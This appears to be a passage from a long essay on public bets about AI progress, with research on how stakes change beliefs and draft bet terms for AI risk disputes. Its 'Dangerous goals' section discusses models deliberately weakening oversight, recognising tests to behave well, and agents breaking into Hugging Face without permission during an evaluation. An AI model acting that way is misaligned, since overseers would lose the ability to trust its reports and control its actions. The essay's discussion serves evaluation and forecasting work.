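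Three months later, a reader gave GPT-4 the same exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100, above the 60 needed for an A, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan writes that he had expected a C that year, a B after three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. He first suspected that the model had trained on his published answers, but friends who knew the field told him it hadn't.

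If each exam had a 50% chance of an A and the results were independent, the chance of five or more A's out of six would be 7 in 64, or about 11%. After GPT-4's result, Caplan put his own chance of winning at only 10–15%. Again assuming independence, that implies about a 90% chance of an A on each exam. The real results would not be independent, since one AI would sit all six, but he had almost reversed his forecast because of a single exam.

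He still refused to concede, because he had a small chance of winning by luck and inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to pay. Those are sensible financial reasons to hold out, so a refusal to concede need not mean that someone's opinion is unchanged. In February 2025, Manifold users gave him a 7% chance of winning. The bet still appears to be open.

A reader of Caplan's first post had pointed out that someone who, like Caplan, always predicts that a new technology will disappoint may be right 95% of the time and still miss every technology that transforms the world until the change is obvious. Caplan called GPT-4 an exception that proved his rule, so he changed his mind about this technology but kept the rule that had misled him.

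### Litt's bet on *Annals* papers

Besiroglu had switched sides by March 2025, when he argued with Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who often disputed exaggerated claims about AI. Litt expected models to do high-quality research within a couple of decades, and Besiroglu thought it would be sooner. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms of their bet. Besiroglu wins if the best models available in March 2030 can write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. The AI must do the research without detailed guidance and may use up to $100,000 of computing per paper.

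Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750, which implies a 25% chance, so he could have taken the bet even if he thought such papers were unlikely. He had also co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, so his new work, as well as his earlier loss, could have led him to change sides.

Litt was the sole judge of his own bet, but he made this less worrying by explaining how he would use his discretion. The AI would have to produce such papers repeatedly, though a single achievement as great as proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would be enough. If models could write great papers in only some parts of number theory, the right ruling would be unclear, and he intended to lean towards Besiroglu.

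Daniel Litt's confidence fell in stages. In Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he said a 25% chance of losing felt a little low but was still close to his view. The interviewer remarked that Litt and Besiroglu had moved towards each other's positions. In a February 2026 essay, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, Litt wrote that he now expected to lose and thought he had misjudged what even existing models could do.

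In May, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, and MINT's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) cites a report that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers would recommend it to the *Annals* without hesitation. On 1 August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. It spent less than $2,000 on each, according to Willison (2026), about a fiftieth of the bet's budget. Litt conceded within days, more than three and a half years before the deadline. No AI-generated paper had yet appeared in the *Annals*, and he said in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that the criterion "still has not happened" but soon would.

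Litt had expected that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, because he imagined a system that did mathematics roughly as people do. The actual models were extremely uneven. They lacked many human skills, and their best work covered what he called a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do. But they could draw on far more of the literature than any person, and they could reach the required standard without some of the skills he had thought essential.

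A Manifold user had anticipated one such route, in which an AI writes an *Annals* paper by disproving a conjecture. A single counterexample disproves a universal claim, and an AI can search an enormous number of constructions for one without inventing a new theory. Litt and Besiroglu had meant the bet to test whether models had an absolute advantage over top mathematicians, but Litt called it "a very poor proxy" for that even before he conceded. He said some mathematicians write *Annals* papers much more often than he does, but he can still prove things they can't. An AI could likewise produce excellent papers and leave plenty for people to do.

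He could have cited the proxy's weakness to deny that he had lost, but he kept to the agreed criterion and treated that weakness as a separate matter. Conceding early also cost him money. If he could otherwise have invested the $750 at 4% until March 2030, he gave up about $100 in returns, plus the value of any remaining chance of winning. If that chance was 5%, it was worth another $50, because the difference between winning and losing was $1,000. These sums are small, but they make an early concession somewhat better evidence of a changed mind than a payment on the due date.

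Events soon supported his decision. In the interview with Epoch AI, Litt had predicted that AI would not solve any of the Millennium Prize problems, seven of the most famous in mathematics, on its own within ten years. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models that November to prove a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable proof. How far Alpöge guided the models would affect whether Litt's forecast was strictly wrong and whether the bet's special exception applied, but it matters much less to his old view that AI was missing the main ingredients for such problems.

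He gave up his timeline and his idea of which skills a good paper requires, but he still believes there is more to mathematics than solving problems. In September, after conceding, he discussed the unit-distance result in Li and Litt (2026), in *The Mathematician's Guide to AI*, and argued that models still struggle with intuition, building theories and finding the right questions.

### People who moved without a bet

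The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had no bet to settle, but he changed his mind about as much as any of the people who lost theirs. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason, as it had been for Litt.

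Other people changed their views a lot without betting. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's work on the olympiad, recalled that in 2021 his doctoral adviser asked him to predict AI's score on MATH in July 2025. He said 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic. According to figures quoted in the same review of the gold medals, the median forecast for AI's first olympiad gold moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, long before anyone won or lost Christiano's bet.

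It is therefore hard to argue that these bettors needed a stake to change their minds. Each did so because AI improved, and mostly before they paid anything. Barnett expected to lose four months before he conceded, and Litt about six months before. Christiano changed his forecast substantially with no money involved.

But the bets did make some of them examine their claims more closely. Christiano looked up old olympiad problems before settling on a number. Barnett inspected the MATH dataset after betting on it, though he should have done so before. Litt had to specify what would count as an *Annals* paper, how much it could cost and whether one paper would be enough, which later let him distinguish being wrong about the date from having chosen a poor proxy. Patel's change of mind is just as real, but readers have to rely on his account of what he used to think. Anyone can compare Barnett's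 and Litt's old and new positions, because their bets recorded the old ones with dates and odds.

This advantage may not extend to people in general. Barnett and Litt chose to bet in public and to explain themselves afterward, so they are probably more willing than most people to admit a mistake. Someone who paid without comment, or stopped answering emails, would have left much less evidence to study.

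### Timelines moved further than estimates of danger

None of the losers' accounts includes a new probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Barnett gave before-and-after dates for two kinds of AI, but no figure for danger. Litt's bet was about mathematics. Patel's announcement was about when AI would surpass people, not what it would do afterwards.

Christiano's planned update on hard takeoff came closest to addressing the risk of catastrophe, since a sudden jump in capability would leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% after a hard takeoff and 10% after a gradual one. Moving from a 30% to a 50% chance of a hard takeoff would raise their overall risk from 19% to 25%. Christiano did not publish his own conditional estimates with the bet, so even if he updated exactly as promised, nobody could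 calculate how much his overall estimate of the risk should rise.

The milestone bet is more disappointing because Barnett and Besiroglu made it in response to a warning about "extremely dangerous levels of capability", but bet on test scores, a training budget, a robot and a car instead. A commenter objected that an AGI might take over every country on Earth and still be unable to wash dishes. If so, failing to reach some of the milestones would not have been reassuring, and reaching two of them did not show that the danger had arrived.

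Caplan has published his views on both AI progress and extinction risk. His forecast for AI's exam results proved wrong in 2023, but he was still scoffing at extinction when he made his second end-of-the-world bet in 2026. An AI's A in labour economics should have changed his view of extinction only if he had thought the risk low because he expected slow progress. He evidently has some other reason for his contempt, so he isn't necessarily being stubborn, though someone who fears AI might say he is.

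## What experiments show about stakes, forecasts and belief change

Barnett, Litt and Caplan might have revised their views of AI even without betting. Experiments can separate the effect of a bet from the effect of the news by giving some people a stake, or asking them to make forecasts, and comparing them with people who have no stake and make no forecasts.

A bet could have three effects. Suppose a commentator believes there is a 20% chance of an AI crash but says 50% on television. If the prospect of a bet makes the commentator say 20%, listeners are better informed, but the commentator's own belief hasn't changed. If the commentator then studies company accounts for the bet and lowers the belief to 10%, forecasting has changed it. If no crash happens and the belief falls to 5%, the result has changed it again. Someone who compared only the first and last statements would see a fall of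 45 percentage points, but 30 of those points came from the commentator no longer exaggerating.

### Payment and partisan answers

Most research on whether stakes change what people say is about American politics. Democrats and Republicans give different answers to factual questions, such as whether the deficit rose under President Clinton. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested whether partisans really hold different beliefs or just want to praise their own party and criticise the other. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by about 60%. When people could also earn a little by admitting they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80%, which suggests many confident partisan answers were guesses.

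In *You Cannot be Serious* (2015), Prior, Sood and Khanna asked nationally representative samples about economic facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. A total of 2,129 people completed the surveys in 2004 and 2008. Prior and colleagues measured bias as the percentage of answers that erred in favor of the respondent's party, minus the percentage that erred in the other direction. The table compares their results with those of a 2025 experiment by the political scientist Matthew Graham, who measured the gap between the parties in standard deviations.

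| Survey | What people were offered | Bias or gap without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 and 2008 combined | $1 or $2 per correct answer | 11.5 points | 6.1 points |
| 2008 only | $2 per correct answer | 9.9 points | 3.8 points |
| 2008 only | No money, but an appeal for accuracy | 9.9 points | 3.4 points |
| 2025 | $2 for a correct economic forecast | 0.44 standard deviations | 0.38 standard deviations |

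The unpaid appeal worked about as well as the money. It told people that the questions had right and wrong answers, said in red type that accuracy was really important, and promised to show them their scores. The standard errors of the 2008 estimates are more than half as large as the effects, so the estimates can't show which method is better, but they give no reason to think money is essential.

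Without an incentive, people in these surveys who knew more about politics gave more biased answers. The incentives removed this pattern, which is encouraging for bets between experts. But the incentives had only about half as much effect when the questions mentioned President Bush. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason to worry about bets in which everyone knows which side each person represents.

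### What payment reveals

Researchers disagree about why payment works. People may know the truth and misreport it unless someone pays them to be honest. Or they may have no ready answer and guess that the economy is doing well because their party is in power, in which case money makes them think harder. In 2008, the typical respondent spent 30 seconds on the screen that offered payment, compared with nine seconds on the ordinary introduction, so respondents at least noticed the offer. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review that Bullock co-wrote, concludes that partisan gaps often don't reflect sincere, considered differences of belief, but that their causes are hard to determine.

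Paid respondents may also give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct. Someone who thinks the government falsifies its unemployment figures can still name the official figure and collect the money. Similarly, a person who bets on an official growth statistic shows what they expect the statisticians to publish, which may differ from how much they think the economy will grow.

Other researchers think most of the disagreement is sincere. In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman say there is limited evidence that people answer insincerely on divisive subjects. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* describes an experiment by Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar in which offering people money for correct answers only slightly reduced the divide. Those offered money were also just as likely as the others to choose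 a partisan news source. This is discouraging, because a stake is supposed to make people look for the best information, even from the other side.

Across the American experiments, paying people for correct answers reduces partisan bias by about a third on average. Stakes therefore change what people say but leave most of the disagreement in place.

Graham's experiment is the most like a bet, because nobody could know the answers yet. Dolan (2025) reports in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* that Graham recruited more than 2,800 American adults in April and May 2025 to predict GDP growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released. Offering $2 made people spend longer on the questions and look up more information, but the small fall in the partisan gap was not statistically significant. Their written reasoning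 hardly changed either. Graham concluded that the gap was mostly genuine, though he could not rule out a small effect of payment. The result may not hold for every forecast, since incentives in another experiment reduced the partisan gap in expected inflation by about 70%.

A bet on AI risk can therefore help expose exaggeration, but it won't do much if both sides already mean what they say. LeCun and Yampolskiy have defended their positions for years, and neither seems to be pretending. A stake might make either of them give a more careful estimate, but the experiments give little reason to expect the two estimates to be close.

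### Trading on the climate

Changing what someone believes is harder than changing what they report. In *Participating in a climate prediction market increases concern about global warming*, Cerf, Matz and MacIver (2023) tested whether betting could change beliefs. In two experiments, they gave Americans $20 each to bet on events such as wildfires, heatwaves and the extent of Antarctic sea ice, and surveyed them before and after.

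The first experiment had 143 participants, about half of whom believed that the world was warming. Seventy people could trade with one another for about a month, while the other 73 did nothing. The market had no overall effect on concern about climate change. In an exploratory analysis, traders who won more bets did become more concerned, but winning was not randomly assigned, so the winners may have differed from the losers in other ways.

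The second experiment was larger and had a better control group. For 35 days, one group received a daily bet about the climate and the other a daily bet about sports or entertainment. At the end, concern about climate change was 0.12 points higher in the climate group on a seven-point scale, only 2% of the scale's range. Support for action rose by a similar amount. The effect on knowledge was much larger, with average scores of 10.0 in the climate group and 8.4 in the control group.

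The increase in concern did not depend on whether people won their bets. The researchers had set the early thresholds badly, so almost all the first bets resolved in the direction a climate sceptic might expect. People became more concerned anyway, so being proved wrong probably wasn't what changed their minds. Five weeks of reading about the climate may have done so instead. The control group did not do this reading, so the experiment can't show whether the reading alone would have worked just as well.

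The results also call for caution because Cerf and colleagues analysed only the 664 of 1,005 recruits who had wagered at least $10 and placed at least 15 bets. If different kinds of people dropped out of the climate group than the sports group, the remaining groups may have differed for reasons unrelated to the market. Cerf and colleagues reported evidence that the random assignment had worked, but this doesn't rule out such a difference. They also didn't test whether the changes lasted after the market closed.

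### Forecasting tournaments and moderation

In a forecasting tournament, people compete to be the most accurate across many numerical predictions. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes thought this might reduce political polarisation. According to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), people tend to express political opinions as stark alternatives, such as a ruinous trade war or the rescue of American factory workers. A tournament makes them state these opinions as probabilities and rewards them for revising the probabilities as they learn new facts.

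Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, reports that in a two-year forecasting tournament on American domestic politics, people who actively made forecasts had less polarised policy preferences than people who did not. They also saw both their own politics and the other side's as more moderate.

It is hard to tell how much of this moderation the tournament caused, because people who keep making forecasts for two years may be unusually patient or open-minded to begin with. Moving towards the middle also makes people less accurate if the true risk from AI is very high or very low, even if it makes them easier to talk to.

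A tournament also takes far more work than a typical bet, because participants make many forecasts over a long period. Two people who make a single bet may spend an afternoon on the terms and then not think about it again for years. Even sustained work may do little to change beliefs about AI, as the 2023 adversarial collaboration suggests.

### How experts explain failed forecasts

When a forecast turns out wrong, people can change their minds or explain the result away. Tetlock began studying this in the 1980s, when he asked experts on world politics for forecasts and returned to them after the events. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that American liberals had feared President Reagan was pushing the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change. Neither group expected Mikhail Gorbachev's radical reforms, but nearly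 everyone felt vindicated afterwards. Conservatives, for example, said American pressure had forced the Soviets to change.

The experts were also far too confident. When they said they were 80% sure, they were right only about half the time. Two of their defences are particularly relevant to bets:

- *Almost right.* The predicted event nearly happened, and would have happened but for some small accident.
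- *Wrong only about timing.* The event has not happened yet, but it will.

Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts denied that history had nearly gone another way when the idea threatened their preferred account of the past, but embraced it when it could defend one of their failed forecasts. Both tendencies were strongest in experts who liked simple explanations and firm conclusions. CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's later book on expert judgement includes bad luck as another defence.

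Any of these defences can be true. Julian Simon was probably lucky to win his bet on metal prices, and Britain left the European Union only a month too late for Mark Steyn to win his. Timing is a more credible explanation if the bettor mentioned it beforehand. Remmelt, for example, gave his later date of 2029 for an AI crash in advance, but he still has to accept it as a deadline too.

*Forecasting tournaments* (2014), which Tetlock co-wrote, argues that tournaments make such defences harder to sustain. A commentator who says that something "might happen" could mean a chance anywhere from 10% to 90%, so almost no result can prove the commentator wrong. Numerical forecasts on many questions produce a track record that others can compare. A single public bet also removes the vagueness, but it does much less to rule out excuses, because a claim to have been unlucky or almost right is easier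 to believe once than 20 times in a row.

### Psychologists and failed replications

In *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021), McDiarmid and colleagues tracked what research psychologists believed before and after four large projects that repeated well-known experiments. According to McDiarmid's dissertation, *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021), 1,096 participants first read summaries of the original results and estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial.

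The psychologists later changed their minds in the right direction and by about as much as they had predicted. But they moved less than they should have if they trusted the new results, according to a Bayesian model that combined each person's original beliefs with the strength of the replication evidence. Their mistake was therefore to underestimate how much the evidence ought to move them.

This is useful for research on cruxes, which depends on people's predictions of how they would update. UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021) also emphasises that the psychologists were good at predicting their own reactions. But they were predicting their response to a specific kind of evidence in their own field. It is much harder for someone to predict how an AI accident in 2030 would change their estimate of extinction by 2100.

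The researchers found no evidence that psychologists became more critical of replications that threatened their existing beliefs, or that people with a personal investment in an effect updated less. People who were more intellectually humble updated slightly more. These results are more encouraging than Tetlock's, perhaps because a large replication tests a claim directly and is harder to explain away than the collapse of a superpower.

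In an experiment on political facts, ordinary voters were also cautious, updating their beliefs about 73% as far as Bayes' rule required. They responded almost perfectly to information that fitted their beliefs and too weakly to information that did not, but the two sides did not move further apart.

To see how much this caution might matter in a bet, suppose an observer thinks two theories are equally likely, and the result favours one of them by five to one. A perfect Bayesian would raise that theory's probability from 50% to 83%. An observer who applies only 73% of the evidence's strength, measured in log odds, would raise it to 76%. If the result favours the theory by only 1.4 to one, as the metals bet might have favoured Simon's, the perfect Bayesian would reach 58% and the cautious observer 56%. At this level of caution, choosing a more informative event changes beliefs far more than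 making people better at updating.

### From experiments to public bettors

Most people in these experiments were anonymous, had no reputation to protect and risked at most $20 of someone else's money. Well-known people who bet on AI have usually argued for their positions for years, and their friends, employers or readers may expect them to continue. Cerf and colleagues thought anonymity was one of the advantages of their market because it let a climate sceptic change position without losing face, a protection that people who bet publicly don't have.

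Publicity could also help, because a bettor may prepare more carefully when people are watching. The early concessions by Barnett and Litt don't show whether it does, since both men had volunteered to bet. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned prominent opponents to bet in public, bet in private or argue without betting, so the effect of publicity on the bettors is unknown.

The evidence for the usual advice on designing a bet is uneven:

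| Design feature | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| Asking explicitly for accuracy and reporting the score | Fairly good for honest reporting: in one randomised survey, an appeal worked about as well as $2 per answer |
| Letting people say they don't know | Good for partisan facts, but untested for AI risk |
| Asking many questions over several weeks | Some: the climate market improved knowledge and slightly changed attitudes, but for an unknown time |
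| Writing down in advance how each result would change your mind | Indirect: psychologists predicted their own updates well, but this does not show that predicting made them update more |
| Using a neutral resolver | Plausible, but the climate experiments did not compare neutral resolvers with partisan ones |
| Raising the stake | Plausible, but these experiments did not test sums that would hurt to lose |
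| Making the bet public | Plausible, but publicity may also make people defend their side |

People who follow a public bet may be more likely to change their minds than the bettors, since most of them have never staked their reputations on the question. Cerf and colleagues suggest that media reports about a prediction market could influence far more people than take part in it, but they did not test this. Readers who treat a bet as a contest between their side and the other may excuse a loss as readily as the losing bettor does, and unlike the bettor, they never agreed to the terms.

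Audiences may also conclude too much from a win, as some of Simon's supporters did from the metals bet. So a change in the audience's views is encouraging only if the bet was a good test of the dispute.

Researchers could study this cheaply. Before a public bet resolves, they could ask a random sample of readers for their views on the event and on the larger claim. They could then tell half the readers the result of the bet, tell the other half the same facts without mentioning the bet, and ask both groups again a few months later. If both groups' views changed equally, that would suggest the facts caused the change, rather than the bet. If the views of those who heard about the bet changed more, the researchers would still need to check whether the size of the change was reasonable.

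## Drafting bets on four AI risk disagreements

Nobody has tested a complete method for drafting bets on AI risk, but the cases and experiments so far suggest an order of work:

1. Write down the disputed claim, with a date and any conditions, such as the absence of a deliberate slowdown.
2. Record each side's probability for that claim, and for the larger danger behind it, before negotiating.
3. List events that would resolve by the deadline, and keep those to which the two sides give clearly different probabilities.
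4. For each remaining event, ask both sides for their estimate of the larger danger after a "yes" and after a "no". Drop events that would move neither side.
5. Write the criterion, and name the resolver, a substitute and the evidence the resolver may use.
6. Choose the horizon, the stakes and the method of payment.
7. Publish everything, including the promised updates, before any results arrive.

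The 2026 bet on explosive growth is a good model for the fifth step because it names a single data series and has a rule for revisions.

The third step discards events that both sides consider unlikely, and these can be the most informative. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical pace by November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their models, Kokotajlo's, had given that less than a 4% chance. A sceptic would have struggled to find anyone to bet against, yet the evidence for the speed-up later changed the team's forecasts more than any other evidence did. People can still publish promised updates for events like this, even if they can't bet on them.

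### Speed

In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Erdil doubts that AI can keep finding much better ways to use a fixed pool of chips for long enough to produce, say, ten years of progress in six months.

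Any implied probability between 20% and 50% would let both men expect to gain, and the midpoint is 35%. At the rounder odds of 2 to 1, Kokotajlo would stake $1,000 against Erdil's $2,000, which implies 33%. If Kokotajlo's probability is 50% and Erdil's is 20%, Kokotajlo expects to gain 0.5 × $2,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $500, and Erdil expects to gain 0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $2,000 = $400. If Kokotajlo doubts he could enjoy his winnings after an explosion, Erdil could instead pay him $2,000 now and receive $3,000 in 2029 if no explosion has happened.

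Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, offer two definitions that could help with the criterion. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This is vivid but hard to resolve, since no company will ever face that choice. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which a panel could at least sample:

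> The explosion side wins if an AI system that existed by 31 December 2028 matches or beats leading human experts on at least 18 of 20 professional and research tasks. A panel of three chooses the tasks after the system's training ends. Each task must take an expert at least two weeks, and specialists compare the results without knowing who produced them. Unreleased systems count if the developer lets the panel test them. The panel must finish by 30 June 2029. The bet is void if, before 2029, governments or the leading companies enforce a pause of six months or more in training more capable AI.

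The bet includes its last sentence because Kokotajlo's forecast assumes no substantial slowdown. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets have been slow to try conditional questions, partly because they have to refund everyone when the condition fails. Two people who have not yet paid avoid this problem because they can keep their money. Paying 20 experts to work for two weeks each on the test would cost far more than $3,000, so the bettors would need a sponsor or an evaluator already running something similar.

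Kokotajlo could win without being right if AI passed 18 well-defined tasks but could not run a long project, or if it passed them through much larger data centres with no feedback loop. Erdil could do so if a company had such a system and kept it secret. In the discussion of *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, a commenter called fergusq pointed out two similar risks in Metaculus's definition of AGI. A system that is clearly not general might technically pass, which favours people who expect AGI soon, or the question might be too ambiguous ever to resolve, which favours those who don't.

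The developers could manipulate the result most easily, by choosing which models the panel sees. Erdil should not choose the system to be tested or sit on the panel, because he may learn about Google's unreleased models before Kokotajlo does. Kokotajlo should say in advance what probability he would give an explosion by 2035 if none had happened by 2029. Otherwise, he could lose and say he was wrong only about timing. Erdil should say whether an explosion would make him expect people to lose control of AI, or only make him expect very capable AI sooner.

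### Earlier tests of speed

The two men could learn something before 2029 from Erdil's prediction that by 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said 2045 for an AI that could do everything a remote worker does, so his timeline has probably shortened too.

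Both predictions need tighter wording. For the games, a neutral person could randomly choose 50 that have an ending and came out after the AI was trained, then give the AI twice the average player's time to finish each. For the laundry, the bettors could require the robot to break nothing and take less than 120% of the average human time, a rule borrowed from Barnett and Besiroglu's dishwasher milestone, which Manifold reproduces.

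Even then, neither is a very good test, because someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 should also expect AI to be good at video games. Suppose Kokotajlo gave the games a 90% chance and Erdil gave them 75% (both figures are invented). Success would favour Kokotajlo's view by only 1.2 to one, while failure would favour Erdil's by 2.5 to one. Robots are a worse test, since explosive progress in software might take years to reach factories and homes.

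Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research would come closer to the dispute. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR tried to do this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Their findings and some related estimates give very different numbers for what sounds like the same thing:

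| What the figure describes | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement of progress on well-specified tasks | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Progress attributable to AI, according to Lifland and colleagues | 1.7 times |
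| Work done by researchers, by Cotra's estimate | about 10 times |
| Work done by researchers, by Anthropic staff's own reports | about 12 times |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how the figures of 2 and 10 could describe the same speed-up, with 2 measuring the overall pace of AI progress and 10 measuring research labour. More computing power also improves models, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace on their own. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, labour must increase by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Researchers also need more labour to keep up the pace as they use up the easier ideas, so Cotra raises the figure to roughly ten. The estimate is very uncertain, but a bettor who wrote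 only that AI would make research "five times faster" could already have won or could still be far from winning, depending on which measure is used.

A bet on faster AI progress must define its baseline just as carefully. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra's summary compares it with the previous twelve months. The threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The company can meet that threshold if it expects progress to double, even if it hasn't observed the doubling. According to its amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, it met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. The company's expectations would therefore have settled a bet on whether it would cross its own threshold.

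Outsiders can't check most of METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who saw it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, the part that bears directly on Erdil's argument. It also shows that the speed-up is clear only if the data include unreleased models, since the public models fit a single jump followed by ordinary progress.

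An early test that allows for these problems might read:

> The acceleration side wins if, by 31 December 2027, METR or another outside evaluator with similar access publishes a central estimate that a leading developer's models are improving at least four times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate must come from a capability index, not from staff surveys. If no such evaluator publishes an estimate during 2027, the bet is void.

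A threshold of four is well above METR's present range, so nobody could win by choosing a favourable analysis of the 2026 data. The draft excludes surveys because METR's May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that a staff survey was little evidence of the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions poorly. The acceleration side could win falsely if developers trained models to do well on the index, and the other side could win falsely if the index no longer measured the best models well. A developer could also void the bet by refusing access. Erdil should say beforehand what speed-up would convince him that the feedback loop is real, and Kokotajlo should say what figure would make him doubt it.

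### Dangerous goals

Patel's guests also discussed how well much more powerful AIs would treat people, and how much it matters that today's mostly seem to be nice. One source of evidence is the alignment assessments that developers publish about their models. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example, METR examined Anthropic's case that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was "very low but not negligible". A bet could rely on outside reviews of this kind:

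> The dangerous-goals side wins if, by 31 December 2028, at least two of three named outside evaluators conclude in writing that a frontier model deliberately weakened its developer's oversight during ordinary use, for a purpose no person gave it. The evaluators must have seen the unredacted evidence and be free to disclose whether redactions affect their conclusions. Models that researchers trained to misbehave do not count.

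The bettors should not rely on the developer's own public conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Neither version was false, but someone who had bet on the public wording would have been misled about how close the result was.

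Giving evaluators access reduces this problem. Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly. In the November assessment of acceleration, METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether important findings depended on the missing material. The bet requires evaluators to have the same freedom. But they still depend on developers for future access, so they may hesitate to publish the most damaging conclusion. Requiring two out of three evaluators to agree makes it harder for one hostile or overly friendly evaluator to decide the bet.

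People could agree on all the facts and still dispute the model's purpose. For example, OpenAI's agents acted without permission when they broke into Hugging Face, but they were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Someone could say they were pursuing their own goal, or that they were pursuing an assigned goal by forbidden means. If the pessimist thinks forbidden means are dangerous enough, the parties should drop the wording about purpose and bet on unauthorised action. The sceptic would then need better odds, because the bet would cover more cases.

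A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. According to PulseAugur, METR raised this concern about the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. As an invented example, suppose a test catches 80% of models with dangerous goals and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A safe model is then almost five times as likely as a dangerous one to get a clean result (0.95 / 0.20). If dangerous models usually recognise the test, so that it catches only 30% of them, a safe model is just 1.4 times as likely to get a clean result. A dangerous model would still be six times as likely as a safe one to get a bad result. The draft therefore relies on ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Evaluators would have to search records of real work, and a capable model might hide its actions there too.

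The pessimist is most likely to win wrongly if evaluators mistake a model's ordinary error for a plan, and the sceptic if nobody catches a dangerous model. The developer has the most control over the result, because it decides which records to keep and who sees them. Before the bet starts, the sceptic should say how much a clean record would count if models often recognised that they were being tested. The pessimist should say whether any amount of good behaviour by today's models would be reassuring about stronger ones. If none would, the pessimist can still bet for money but would learn nothing from a "no" result.

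### Society's response

Governments sometimes set their own deadlines, which saves the bettors some work. Al Jazeera (November 2026), in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had asked countries on 23 November to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Someone who expects governments to act in time could bet on it:

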